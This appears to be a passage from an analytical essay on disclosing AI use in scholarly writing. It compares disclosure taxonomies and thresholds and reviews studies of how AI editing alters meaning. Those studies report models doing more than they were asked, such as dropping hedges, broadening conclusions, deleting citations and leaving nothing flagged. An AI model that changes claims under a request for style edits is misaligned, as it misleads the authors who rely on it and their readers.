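| Form (F) | Changes to an existing text | 0 none; 1 spelling; 2 grammar; 3 local style; 4 overall structure |
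| Generation (G) | How the text came about | 0 human-written; 1 AI completed phrases; 2 simple prompt; 3 detailed prompt; 4 conversation; 5 multi-step pipeline |
| Evaluation (E) | Review of the result | 0 none; 1 automated only; 2 partial human review; 3 full human review; 4 multi-stage or independent review |
| Intent (I) | Why the author used AI | 0 no use or unspecified; 1 correcting language; 2 transforming existing text; 3 producing new text; 4 ideas, framing or argument |
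| Control (C) | Who directed the process | 0 human; 1 human, with AI under narrow constraints; 2 human guiding an exchange; 3 mostly AI, with human approval; 4 largely autonomous AI |
| Traceability (T) | What records exist | 0 none; 1 informal notes; 2 prompts or excerpts; 3 full logs and drafts; 4 independently verifiable records |

An author can apply a code such as F3, G0, E3 to a whole document, a section or a single paragraph. This code describes a text that a human wrote, someone polished, and a human reviewed in full. A paragraph that AI generated from a short prompt and nobody read would be G2, E0. The facets therefore separate how a text was produced from whether anyone checked it, which the task lists cannot do.

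The Form facet records how much a text changed but not who changed it, so F4 could mean that the model reorganised the author's argument or that the author reorganised the model's. Each facet also allows only one level, so a document in which AI did several different things has to be given the dominant one.

The core facets allow 5 × 6 × 5 = 150 combinations, and all six allow 18,750. Authors may not be able to use such fine distinctions consistently. Xexéo coded the article itself as T2 for traceability in one place and T3 in others. Xexéo also coded it as E3, meaning human review of the entire text, but the explanation describes review of the article's "conceptual structure and main claims", which sounds more like the partial review of E2. Xexéo warns that the model will look more rigorous than it is if authors cannot reliably tell neighbouring levels apart, and calls for tests of whether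 different people give the same text the same codes.

### One article in four schemes

Suppose a public-health researcher in Indonesia has data showing a sudden drop in visits to a clinic. She discusses it with an AI model, which suggests that a new bus timetable made the clinic harder to reach. She obtains the timetables, runs the analysis herself and finds that it supports the explanation. The model drafts the article in Indonesian from her detailed notes. She reorganises the draft and replaces about half of its sentences. The model then translates the result into English and polishes the translation. She checks every figure against her data and compares the translation with the original line by line. She has kept the prompts for the draft and the translation, but deleted the conversation about the buses.

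| What happened | CRediT | STM | 18 tasks | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggested the central idea | Conceptualization | No category | Idea generation or hypothesis development | I4 |
| AI wrote the first draft | Original drafting | Drafting | Drafting | G3 |
| AI translated the text | Original drafting | Translation | Translation | I2, hidden by I4 |
| AI polished the English | Review and editing | Language improvement | Editing or rewriting | F3, hidden by F4 |
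| She reorganised the draft | Review and editing | No category | No category | F4 |
| She checked the figures and translation | Validation, at least for the figures | No category | No category | E3 |

The CRediT statement assigns every role to her because she is the only person involved, so it would look the same if she had never used a chatbot.

The 18 tasks on STM's list cover all four kinds of AI help in this article, so here they do best as a record of what AI did. But the "idea generation" label doesn't show that the article depends on the model's idea, because it would also apply if the model had suggested a minor side question. The list also has no way to show that half the draft is now hers or that she checked the translation.

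The facet codes for the article as a whole are F4, G3, E3, I4, C2 and T2. They show that a person guided the process and reviewed the result, but they omit the translation, because a single intent level cannot cover both translation and ideas. Coding each section separately would not help much, since the idea about the buses belongs to no particular paragraph. T2 means that some records survive, but it does not show that the missing record is the one a prize committee would most want to see.

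A few plain sentences would describe these contributions better than any of these codes: the model suggested the timetable explanation, the author tested it, about half of the model's draft remains, and the author compared the translation with the original. AID's free-text entries have room for most of this. Codes are still useful for searching thousands of papers, and structured forms can make disclosures more complete, as *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) found for one form. Respondents to the first round of the global consultation wanted a common structure with room for description.

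### When AI did most of the work

All the AI lists are designed for work that a person did with help on some parts. When AI did most of the intellectual work, a complete list of its tasks is long but not very informative. Readers then need to know what the person did.

In Xexéo's article, for example, the AI system drafted successive versions, organised the paper, proposed terminology, expanded the literature review and suggested links to existing frameworks. On a task list, Xexéo would have to tick almost everything relevant to a paper of this kind. The description of the human part is more useful for judging how far the article reflects its author's thinking. Xexéo came up with the idea of marking texts with their AI use, chose the initial dimensions, rejected formulations that did not work, and corrected the model when it mistook "conversationality" for "conservation".

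In mathematics, where a model may produce an entire proof, Google DeepMind proposed in 2026 that AI-assisted results should come with a level of autonomy and a human–AI interaction card. Levels are easy to compare across papers, but they leave out much of how a result was produced. Suppose a model attempts 500 open problems and a mathematician picks out the three correct proofs. The AI would look almost fully autonomous because no human wrote any part of those proofs, even though the mathematician may have spent weeks rejecting plausible but incorrect ones. Readers who see only the three successes will also overestimate how reliable the model is. A card could record the selection if it covers the failed attempts as well as the conversation that led to each proof.

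CRediT becomes useful again here because it was designed to describe people's contributions. Authors could claim only the roles they performed themselves and describe the AI's work separately. When a publisher asked whether GAIDeT could simply extend CRediT, Serhii Nazarovets, one of GAIDeT's developers, similarly suggested that journals could print the human roles followed by the tasks delegated to AI. For this to work, authors would have to stop claiming a role merely for prompting a model to perform it, and CRediT's current definitions do not settle whether prompting counts.

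### Naming a use does not make it disclosable

A taxonomy names kinds of AI use but does not determine which of them an author must disclose. Schoenenberger, McNeice and van Rossum, who worked on the STM list, stress that it is not meant to harmonise publishers' policies. Each publisher must still decide whether to permit an activity, whether authors must declare it to editors and reviewers, and whether the declaration must appear in the published article. For example, two journals could adopt the same list, but only one might require authors to declare AI translation.

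The 18 tasks work the same way. Weaver and colleagues want authors to report a use only if it also passes a separate test of whether AI substantively influenced the work. But authors filling in a form may not notice the distinction. They may think a checkbox for "editing or rewriting" means they must report every corrected comma, and that they needn't report an AI objection that changed the conclusion because there is no checkbox for criticism.

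## Tests for when an AI contribution must be disclosed

A list of AI tasks can serve as a disclosure rule only if it comes with a test for deciding which uses authors must report. At least five such tests exist, and each gives the wrong answer for some ordinary work.

### Any use at all

Under the simplest test, authors must disclose every use of AI, however small. They don't have to judge whether a use is significant, so they can't justify leaving out a large contribution by calling it minor. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that two of the four major computer science societies have a rule close to this one.

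A rule that requires people to disclose any use of AI is difficult to apply, because people often use AI without choosing to. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, point out that search engines, scholarly indexes, word processors and laboratory equipment now have AI built in. A historian who finds a source through an ordinary web search may have relied on AI to rank the results. Under the rule, she would have to disclose the search, if she even knew AI was involved, and her readers would learn nothing useful from it. If the rule were taken literally, hardly anyone could truthfully declare that they used no AI.

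Many disclosures already cover minor uses of AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi analysed 13,867 disclosure statements from two AI conferences and found that authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code. The computer scientists they surveyed thought these uses needed disclosure less than help with research design did. Polishing and coding may be the most common uses, so authors weren't necessarily hiding more important ones.

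*Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes a better version of the rule. Authors would tell editors about all AI use, "with no exceptions", and tell readers only in proportion to the risk that AI influenced the science. Editors could then check an author's idea of what is trivial, and readers would not have to read about trivial uses. But the historian still can't report AI use she doesn't know about, and someone still needs a test for what readers should see.

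### Share of the text

Another option is to require disclosure when AI wrote more than a set share of the text, such as 20%. That share is hard to calculate, even though a number looks objective. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 words, and the author keeps 500 of them and adds 1,000 of her own. The AI wrote all of the first draft but only a third of the finished article. If she then has the model polish her own 1,000 words, it is unclear whether they still count as hers. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) expect that separating human from AI contributions will become impractical as AI features spread through word processors. This is one of their reasons for leaving the disclosure of AI editing to authors.

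A disclosure test based on the percentage of AI-generated text would fail even if that percentage could be measured perfectly. Suppose a clinical researcher asks a model which statistical test to use, and the one it recommends turns a borderline result into a significant one. The model has contributed only the test's name to the article, perhaps three words. An AI-translated article would score 100%, even though every claim in it is the author's.

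### Replaceability

Under a replaceability test, people must disclose AI help if they could not have produced comparable work without it. This fits the aim of fair credit, because readers assume that whoever signs the work has the skills it required. A statistician who has a model write routine code still has those skills, while someone who signs an analysis they could never have run lacks them.

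However, being able to do a task is different from having done it. Suppose a sociologist has a model sort 2,000 interview answers into themes. She has the training to do it by hand in a few weeks, so the model's help is replaceable and the test would not require her to disclose it. Readers still need to know, because the model may sort the answers differently and make mistakes she would not make. The test can also require too much disclosure. An author with weak English may be unable to fix her own prepositions, so she would have to disclose a grammar check that a native speaker would not.

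Fang, Wen and Lee note in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* that readers cannot reliably assess replaceability unless the writer informs them. Writers may not know either, since an idea can seem obvious once someone else has suggested it.

### Intentional and substantial use

Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, argue that disclosure should be mandatory only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional when someone directly employs the AI "with a specific goal or purpose in mind". It is substantial when it produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports or elaborates on a study's conclusions, or when it "directly affects the content of the research/publication". To make this easier to apply, they give three criteria, any one of which is enough:

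- AI makes decisions that directly affect the results;
- AI generates content, data or images;
- AI analyses content, data or images.

Requiring intent exempts the historian's web search, since she did not set out to use AI. Resnik and Hosseini also sort uses of AI by whether disclosure is mandatory, optional or unnecessary. According to *Disclosing artificial intelligence use in scientific research and publication*, a summary of their paper by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, disclosure is mandatory for uses such as formulating hypotheses, drafting, translating and significantly revising text. It is optional for editing grammar, spelling or organisation, suggesting titles, and giving feedback on existing ideas. It is unnecessary when AI only suggests a clearer word or runs inside a machine such as a genome sequencer.

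The examples don't quite follow from the definition. Feedback from a model is on the optional list, even though it can change a publication's content greatly by persuading an author to reverse a conclusion. Comma corrections are on the list too, though they seem to affect the content directly. The distinction therefore depends mostly on the word "substantial", which people understand differently. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (Lingard, Driessen and Oswald, 2025) reports interviews with 18 medical and health-education journal editors, all of whom wanted authors to disclose substantial use. The editors defined it in various ways, and one called the boundary "a very gray line". Another was unsure whether journals should want to know when authors use AI for a mock peer review.

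Intent is harder to establish with AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little human supervision. Seghers and colleagues describe systems in which a supervising agent selects specialist agents for parts of the work. Suppose a specialist agent discards a tenth of a researcher's data, and this affects her result more than any other decision. She deliberately started the system but never chose that agent or asked for the deletion. If she has to disclose only the uses of AI she specifically intended, she would have no duty to disclose the deletion.

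Resnik and colleagues avoid this in their October 2026 article by treating the use of the whole system as one deliberate act. They still hold that authors need disclose only "substantial and deliberate" uses, but conclude that authors should always disclose research agents because these agents do so much. The disclosure should then cover any substantive difference the AI might have made. This is a sensible repair that would cover the discarded data. Applied to ordinary chatbots, the same principle would also cover the criticism that reversed a conclusion.

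### What a disciplinary peer would need to know

In the global consultation's proposal, published in July 2026, Weaver and colleagues say authors should disclose AI use if it "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or has another substantive influence on the research or its reporting. To decide what is substantive, authors should consider whether a disciplinary peer, meaning a reviewer or reader in their field, would "reasonably need to know" about it to understand how the authors did the research or to assess whether the published work is reliable or valid.

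Authors should take three things into account:

- **Judgement.** Did AI influence or take over a decision that expert researchers would normally make? This counts even if a person later verified the result.
- **Effect.** How far did AI influence the research process or the published content in a way that affects meaning, interpretation or results?
- **Accumulation.** Did many small uses add up to a substantive one?

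Authors generally do not need to disclose spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing or formatting that does not change the meaning. They may disclose more than is required, and should when in doubt.

Accumulation matters because a model can shift an argument without making any single large change. It might turn "suggests" into "shows" in one paragraph, drop a qualification in another and move the main objection to a footnote. Even if each of 100 edits independently has only a 1% chance of altering the meaning, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An author who judges the edits one at a time could approve all of them without noticing the combined risk. The provision's weakness is that authors must remember or record the small uses to add them up, and the proposal gives no indication of how many are too many.

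Weaver and colleagues rejected a numerical threshold because nobody has a clear, reasonably objective way to calculate what proportion of a study's outcomes AI influenced. The three-word statistical test suggests a stronger reason to reject it, since the proportion would often be the wrong thing to measure. Weaver and colleagues still invited respondents to propose quantitative criteria as a supplement.

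Peers may also disagree about what they need. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose AI use) to 5 (always necessary). The average was 2.95, and opinions varied widely. On average, respondents thought disclosure was usually necessary for proposing hypotheses and generating synthetic data, sometimes necessary for drafting and translation, and rarely necessary for edits to improve readability. The respondents were volunteers from one field, recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, so peers in other fields could well rank the tasks differently.

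Respondents to the same survey thought disclosure less necessary when human involvement was high, whereas Weaver and colleagues' consultation would count a delegated decision even if a person had verified it. The survey defined high involvement as the author both contributing most of the work and closely verifying the AI's output, so it cannot show how much checking matters on its own. The consultation's position is safer because a reader who knows about the delegation can judge whether the checking was adequate.

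The peer question also omits credit and confidentiality, since it concerns only method and reliability. An engineer's peers could check a calculation without knowing that an AI service produced it, but a client whose confidential drawings went to that service would want to know. Weaver and colleagues wrote the threshold for peer-reviewed research articles, so the omission isn't a mistake. Anyone who applies it to other professions would need to consider what the client or court needs to know, as well as what peers need to know.

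The threshold is still a proposal. In May 2026, Seghers and colleagues expected to publish the finished standard in December, but consultation was instead scheduled to continue into early 2027. The second round, which STM's *AI disclosure in research* (2026) dates to 9 July, was to run until October, followed by a third round on a draft standard starting in late 2026. In the second round, respondents can comment on the wording and are asked to place themselves on a scale from disclosing all AI use to never disclosing any.

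### The tests applied to the six cases

The table shows whether each test would require disclosure in the six test cases. The limit for the share of text is set at 20%, and the author is assumed to have used AI deliberately in each case.

| Case | Any use | Share of text | Replaceability | Intentional and substantial | Disciplinary peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI corrects grammar | Yes | No | Only if the author could not have corrected it | Optional | No |
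| 2. AI rewrites paragraphs for clarity | Yes | Probably | Only if the author could not have written as clearly | Yes if the revision is significant | Depends on the field |
| 3. AI translates the text | Yes | Yes | Only if the author could not have translated it | Yes | Yes if errors could affect meaning |
| 4. AI writes a first draft from notes | Yes | Yes, unless little of the draft remains | Usually no | Yes | Usually yes |
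| 5. AI proposes the central idea | Yes | No | Yes, unless the author would have had it anyway | Yes | Probably |
| 6. AI criticises the argument and the author changes the conclusion | Yes | No | Yes, unless the author would have found the flaw | Optional by the examples, yes by the definition | Probably |

The tests give different results for translation, which changes all the words but, if it goes well, none of the claims. Under the replaceability test, a bilingual author need not disclose a machine translation even if she never compared it with the original. Readers cannot judge whether this translation is right from her ability to translate, so the consultation's focus on meaning works better, but it depends on the author recognising the risk of mistranslation, which is hardest for someone who cannot read the language well.

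The replaceability test has a similar problem with first drafts. Most professionals could write up their own notes, so under this test they could sign an article that a model had drafted in full and disclose nothing. The two tests designed for research usually require disclosure here, because the model may have decided which findings to emphasise and how to connect them.

A word-count test misses both the central idea and the criticism. Resnik and Hosseini's framework covers the idea, since formulating a hypothesis is on the mandatory list, but its treatment of the criticism depends on whether an author follows the definition or the examples. Under the consultation's proposal, the point about judgement favours disclosing both. The peer question is less decisive for an idea such as the AI-proposed theorem, because its origin doesn't affect the proof. The case for disclosure then depends on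 whether that origin is part of "how the research was conducted". Revising the draft standard to include credit as a reason to disclose could settle this.

No test gives a clear answer for the rewritten paragraphs. The answer in the last column depends on the field because rewording is riskier in philosophy than in engineering.

### How readers and writers judge disclosure

The peer test requires authors to judge what a reader needs, which is a problem if people judge this differently when they are the ones writing. Fang, Wen and Lee tested this in August 2025 using short fictional scenarios, or vignettes. They recruited US adults through the research platform Prolific and analysed answers from 727 of them. Each participant read one vignette and answered yes or no when asked whether the AI use needed to be disclosed.

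Some participants imagined being the reader of a text and others its writer. The text served to evaluate the writer (a job application, for instance), to teach, or to entertain. Every vignette made clear that no rule forbade AI. It also set each of four procedural factors, which describe how the writer used the AI, at high or low:

- *Replaceability* is how far the writer could have produced the text without AI.
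- *Effortfulness* is how much work the writer put in.
- *Intentionality* is how far the writer had a plan and steered the AI towards it.
- *Directness* is how much AI output went into the final text with little or no editing.

Resnik and Hosseini count AI use as intentional when a person employs it for a purpose. Someone who types "write me a cover letter" and accepts the result meets that definition, but in the experiment this would be low intentionality because the model took the lead.

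Fang, Wen and Lee fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes (the share who say yes divided by the share who say no). An odds ratio of 1 means no change. The table shows the effect of moving each factor from low to high separately for each group, because the model has separate terms for how the factors affect writers. The writers' figures come from adding the published coefficients.

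| Factor moved from low to high | Odds ratio for readers | Odds ratio for writers |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Effortfulness | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Intentionality | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| Directness | 2.56 | 2.27 |

Readers were more likely to consider disclosure necessary when the writer could not have managed without AI, let the AI lead, or used its text directly. Neither effort nor the purpose of the text made a significant difference. The result for purpose is surprising, since one might expect people to care more about AI in a job application than in a story.

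The paper's main result is that writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of considering disclosure necessary. The figure comes from a coefficient of −1.593, since e^−1.593 is about 0.203. The drop in the share of people who considered it necessary is smaller than the drop in odds. If 80% of readers wanted disclosure, their odds would be 4, the writers' odds would be about 0.81, and 45% of writers would want it.

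More importantly, the 79.7% holds only at the model's reference levels, where all four factors are low. The writer could not have produced the text alone, made little effort, gave the AI little direction and used its output only indirectly. For other situations, the gap between writers and readers, in log odds, is

−1.593 + 0.447*R* − 0.177*E* + 1.547*I* − 0.119*D*,

where *R*, *E*, *I* and *D* stand for the four factors in the order above, and each is 1 if the factor is high and 0 if it is low.

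If the writer steered the AI deliberately and the other factors stay low, the gap becomes −1.593 + 1.547 = −0.046, an odds ratio of about 0.96, so readers and writers hardly differ. When every factor is halfway between low and high, the gap is −0.744, so writers have about 52% lower odds of wanting disclosure. Overall, readers seem to want disclosure more than writers do, but by much less than the headline figure suggests, and the disagreement is concentrated in cases where the AI took the lead.

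Fang, Wen and Lee also conclude that steering the AI makes readers see less need for disclosure and writers see more. The effect clearly differs between the two groups, but the evidence that writers see more need is weak. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the effect on writers at 0.31 with a standard error of about 0.28, which is compatible with no effect. By the same calculation, directness is the only factor that clearly influenced writers.

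The participants imagined being readers and writers, and they could only answer yes or no, not "only to the editor". People playing the writer may also have said yes to appear honest, in which case the real gap between readers and writers would be wider. The texts included cover letters, tutorials and blog posts, so the results may not carry over to an engineering report or a clinical trial. The paper's own AI statement reports grammar and fluency help with high replaceability, high intentionality and low directness. According to the paper's findings, this is the combination for which readers would see the least need for disclosure.

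### What public judgements can and cannot settle

Studies like these can show where silence is likely to mislead. If readers expect a writer to say when a model took the lead, they will take silence to mean that it did not. The experiment also shows when writers' own judgement is least reliable as a guide to what readers want. Fang, Wen and Lee suggest that writing platforms give stronger reminders about disclosure when the AI appears to have led. A journal could similarly ask writers directly who chose the argument, instead of asking whether their AI use was substantial.

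Public judgements don't clearly support any one of the five tests. Readers cared about directness, which is close to the share of text, and about replaceability. They also cared about who was in charge, which is closer to the consultation's concern with delegated judgement. These considerations can conflict. A bilingual author's unedited AI translation is high in both directness and replaceability, but one raises readers' demand for disclosure and the other lowers it. The regression can estimate which effect is larger on average, but that doesn't determine what the author should disclose.

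What people want to know can also differ from what they need to know. A reader who dislikes AI may want to hear about every corrected comma, while one who trusts it may not want to hear that a model transcribed the interviews. But the second reader needs that disclosure if the model tends to drop the word "not". The word "reasonably" in the consultation's threshold allows for this difference, because it sets the standard at what a peer has good reason to know, and a poll of peers isn't enough to establish that.

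Finding out what peers have good reason to know requires evidence about the tools, such as how often AI translation changes a claim or AI coding of interviews misses a theme. It also requires deciding how much work and stigma authors should bear to inform readers. A survey can record how people feel about that trade-off, but participants who judge a single imaginary text have no reason to think about the burden of a rule that applies to every paper.

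## Where editing ends and drafting begins

Most disclosure tests are lenient about editing, and many authors who use AI on a text would say it only edited their work. Whether this leniency is justified depends on what the edit changed.

### Four kinds of help

An edit can change a text's form (its grammar, wording and sentence structure), its emphasis (what comes first, and what gets more or less attention) or its claims (what is asserted, how certainly and how broadly). The table shows what each kind of help is supposed to change.

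| Kind of help | Form | Emphasis | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Errors only | Stays the same | Stay the same |
| Rewriting | Can change freely | Can change a little | Stay the same |
| Translation | Every word changes | Stays the same | Stay the same |
| Drafting | The model supplies it | The model chooses it | The model turns notes into claims and may add its own |

Grammar software researchers already separate correction from rewriting. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) distinguishes minimal-edit correction, which fixes grammar, spelling and punctuation but keeps the original phrasing, from fluency-oriented correction, which can replace words and restructure sentences to make a text sound native.

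*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (Rudkin, 2026) proposes that authors treat some properties of a manuscript as fixed while they revise its presentation. These include verified facts, necessary qualifications and the claims the author has decided to make. An author can still change them, but should recognise that doing so means reconsidering the argument. Preserving these properties takes priority over other aims, so an editor can shorten a sentence only if its qualification remains. The same rule applies whether a co-author, a reviewer or an AI system made the change.

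Hedges, words such as "may" and "suggests" that signal uncertainty, are easy to mistake for style. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of bias in AI peer review, prompted a model to use fewer hedges and more expressions of certainty without altering the strength of the claims. A model can remove a redundant hedge, such as "possibly" in "may possibly", without altering the claim, but changing "may cause" to "causes" makes the claim stronger.

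Translation raises the same problem. In the engineer's report, a crack that "may" widen became one that "will". Translating technical terms also takes judgement. In *Science Across Languages* (2025), scientists assessed AI translations of their own papers, and their feedback showed that some terms are better left in English. A physicist writing in Spanish might translate an energy "gap" as *salto*, but many would just write "gap".

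### One passage in four versions

Suppose a hospital safety officer writes this in her second language:

> In the two wards we studied, patients falled less often after we install night lights. This suggest that the lighting may help to prevent falls, but also the staffing changed in same month.

She then asks a model for more and more help.

| Help | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correction | In the two wards we studied, patients fell less often after we installed night lights. This suggests that the lighting may help to prevent falls, but the staffing also changed in the same month. | Only the errors |
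| 2. Rewriting for clarity | Patients in both wards fell less often after we installed night lights. This suggests that lighting helps to prevent falls, although staffing also changed that month. | **"May" disappears.** "The lighting" becomes lighting in general, and the staffing change becomes an afterthought |
| 3. Rewriting for brevity | Night lights reduced falls in both wards, despite a change in staffing. | **"Suggests" disappears**, and the claim becomes one of cause and effect |
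| 4. Drafting a conclusion | Night lighting prevents falls. It is a low-cost measure that hospitals should adopt. | **The two wards and the staffing disappear.** The low cost and the recommendation are new |

The word "despite" in version 3 changes the original's meaning. In the original, the staffing change was another possible explanation, since extra night staff could have prevented the falls. "Despite" implies that the lights worked even though the staffing change made falls more likely. The officer might not notice the difference, because version 3 is shorter, grammatical and about the same events.

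### The case for voluntary disclosure

In a 2025 paper, Hosseini and colleagues argue that authors should be free to decide whether to disclose writing assistance, by which they mean using AI to improve the grammar, style and readability of existing text. That definition would cover versions 1 to 3 if the model followed its instructions. They had favoured mandatory disclosure in earlier publications but changed their minds after reconsidering three common reasons for it.

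The first reason for disclosing AI editing is that researchers shouldn't take credit for a machine's work. Hosseini and colleagues reply that nobody acknowledges a dictionary or a word processor, and that people will similarly stop noticing AI editing as it becomes a standard part of writing software. They compare it to the post office, which gets no acknowledgement in a study that collects samples by mail, even though it is indispensable to the study.

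Another reason for disclosure is that it helps readers evaluate a paper's claims. Hosseini and colleagues think it would have to identify the tool, the prompt and the affected sentences to do this. Authors can't easily keep such a record once their wording is mixed with the AI's, so they tend to write a blanket statement that AI improved the text, which does little to help readers assess a particular claim.

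Finally, disclosure is supposed to help editors apply their policies, but Hosseini and colleagues knew of no journal that banned AI writing assistance. Disclosure could also lead reviewers to infer that the author is not a native English speaker and judge the paper less favourably. Hosseini and colleagues would therefore replace written statements with optional checkboxes that become visible only after publication.

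The argument about credit is the most convincing of the three, at least in fields that don't value the prose for its own sake. The argument about bias is a good reason to hide disclosures from reviewers, but a journal could hide mandatory disclosures as easily as voluntary ones. Hosseini and colleagues also call mandatory disclosure superfluous because journals cannot always detect AI text. That objection would apply equally to AI drafting, which they treat as a separate case.

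Hosseini and colleagues' position therefore depends on being able to separate assistance from drafting. They accept that one can gradually turn into the other, but say the difference remains because "GenAI delivers what users request", so an author who asks for better style gets better style. Their footnote includes a peer reviewer's counterexample. Asked to improve and shorten "we didn't find any difference between male and female participants", a model might return "no difference was found across genders", which replaces sex with gender when the author may not have intended it. They respond that authors are responsible for checking the revised text.

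### Whether a request for better style changes only style

Evidence from grammar correction indicates that models often do more than authors ask. Karpo and Chernodub gave seven models sentences from student and learner essays and compared the models' edits with those of human annotators. When GPT-5.4 was asked to correct only grammar and spelling, 58% of its edits matched the annotators'. When it was told to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase, 70% matched, but it made only 31% of the annotators' corrections, down from 51%. An edit that doesn't match isn't necessarily wrong, because a sentence can have several good corrections. Few of these edits may have affected a claim.

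Copy-editing gives a model more freedom. August, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, compared a human copy-editor with a tool built on GPT-4o, using eight paragraphs from draft papers by Ugandan health researchers. They judged 61% of the tool's 83 readability changes to be improvements, compared with 90% of the human's 21. The tool also removed 10 pieces of key information, including citations. Its instructions were to flag unclear passages instead of revising them, but it flagged none, while the human flagged seven. The sample was tiny and the model dates from 2024, but the failure is important because a model that guesses what an unclear sentence means, instead of asking, may replace the author's claim.

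*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three models revised 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. In one example, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite.

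Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models change meaning substantially even when asked for minimal or grammar edits, but their appendix supports a weaker conclusion. They measured change by converting each essay into numbers that represent its meaning and calculating how far those numbers moved. For GPT-5-mini, the shift was 0.013 after a plain request to revise the grammar and 0.042 when the model also received an expert's feedback on the essay. That feedback could concern claims and evidence, so it invited changes beyond grammar. The prompt for "minimal" edits was to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length. On a second measure, that prompt produced a shift of 0.240, compared with 0.051 for grammar alone. The instruction evidently has a large effect on how much the meaning changes, although the Claude example shows that a grammar edit can still change an essay's main argument.

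Paraphrasing is closer to what authors ask for when they want clearer prose. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases changed the degree of certainty expressed. Across the rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiology report offered lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of the scan, and the paraphrase stated it as the explanation.

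Another AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, made these judgements of certainty. Belem and colleagues compared it with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts and found that its judgements matched the group's average more closely than a typical individual's did. But the people agreed only weakly with one another, so some of the changes counted in the study may be too slight for many readers to notice. The study's findings on repetition are more worrying for authors who revise many times. When Claude 4.5 Haiku paraphrased radiology sentences, certainty rose in 20% of cases after one round and in 40% after five. Prompts designed to prevent the problem reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

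Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found that damage to documents accumulated as models edited them. After 20 editing tasks, the three best of the 19 models tested had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The tasks were complex, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and merging it again, so the figure is weak evidence of how much damage polishing prose would do.

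Shortening carries an additional risk because a qualification can look expendable. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom it covers, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Version 4 of the hospital passage makes all three. In one real case, a vascular procedure that "was safe and could be performed successfully" in the patients studied became "a safe and effective treatment option".

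ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 broadened conclusions in 26–73% of summaries, depending on the model and prompt. The conclusions in the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from the originals. Across the models tested, telling them to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts.

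Authors sometimes report summarising as editing. The AI statement in *Predicting suicidal ideation in academic communities using machine learning methods* says that AI was used "solely to improve the English readability" of the text, and one of the two example prompts it gives is to condense a passage to 250 words. The authors say they verified every suggestion, and nothing indicates that a claim changed. Still, a reader who saw only the word "readability" would not expect that the model had chosen what to cut.

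Some rewriting seems to preserve content. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* reports that AI rewrites of 651 surgical trial abstracts were slightly easier to read and kept the scientific content. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in published machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models arrived, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words barely changed. AI editing could explain this, but so could a change in fashion or in the kind of results people publish.

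Drafting gives the model the most influence over claims, and people often have to correct the result. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who edited AI-written drafts reported correcting facts in about 31% of documents. One such change replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at passages that clinicians had replaced in AI-drafted medical notes. They added a hedge where the draft had none in 4,803 passages and removed all hedging in 3,135. The counts don't show whether the clinicians were correcting overconfidence or adding new, uncertain information.

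People who write with a model can also end up taking a different position than they might have taken alone. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who had the model write much of their essay than among people without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. People who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without access.

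These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The experiments still show that a request for better style can change more than style. They do not show that most light edits change a claim, and the evidence on plain grammar correction suggests that most such edits do not.

### The instruction, the tool or the change

A rule could separate editing from drafting by the tool the author used, the instruction they gave or the resulting change. The tool was a reasonable guide when most writing software could do little harm. In August and colleagues' comparison, the free version of Grammarly made only five spelling and grammar corrections and five readability changes. A chatbot can correct a comma or write the whole paper, so readers learn almost nothing from its name about what it did.

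The instruction given to the AI is more informative and easy to record, but it doesn't reliably predict how the text will change. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI revises or edits a text but not when it checks grammar. In his informal comparison, prompts to "check grammar, spelling, and similar" and to "edit manuscript" produced nearly identical results. A chatbot asked to check grammar may also offer to improve clarity and flow, and an author who accepts may still think of the exchange as proofreading.

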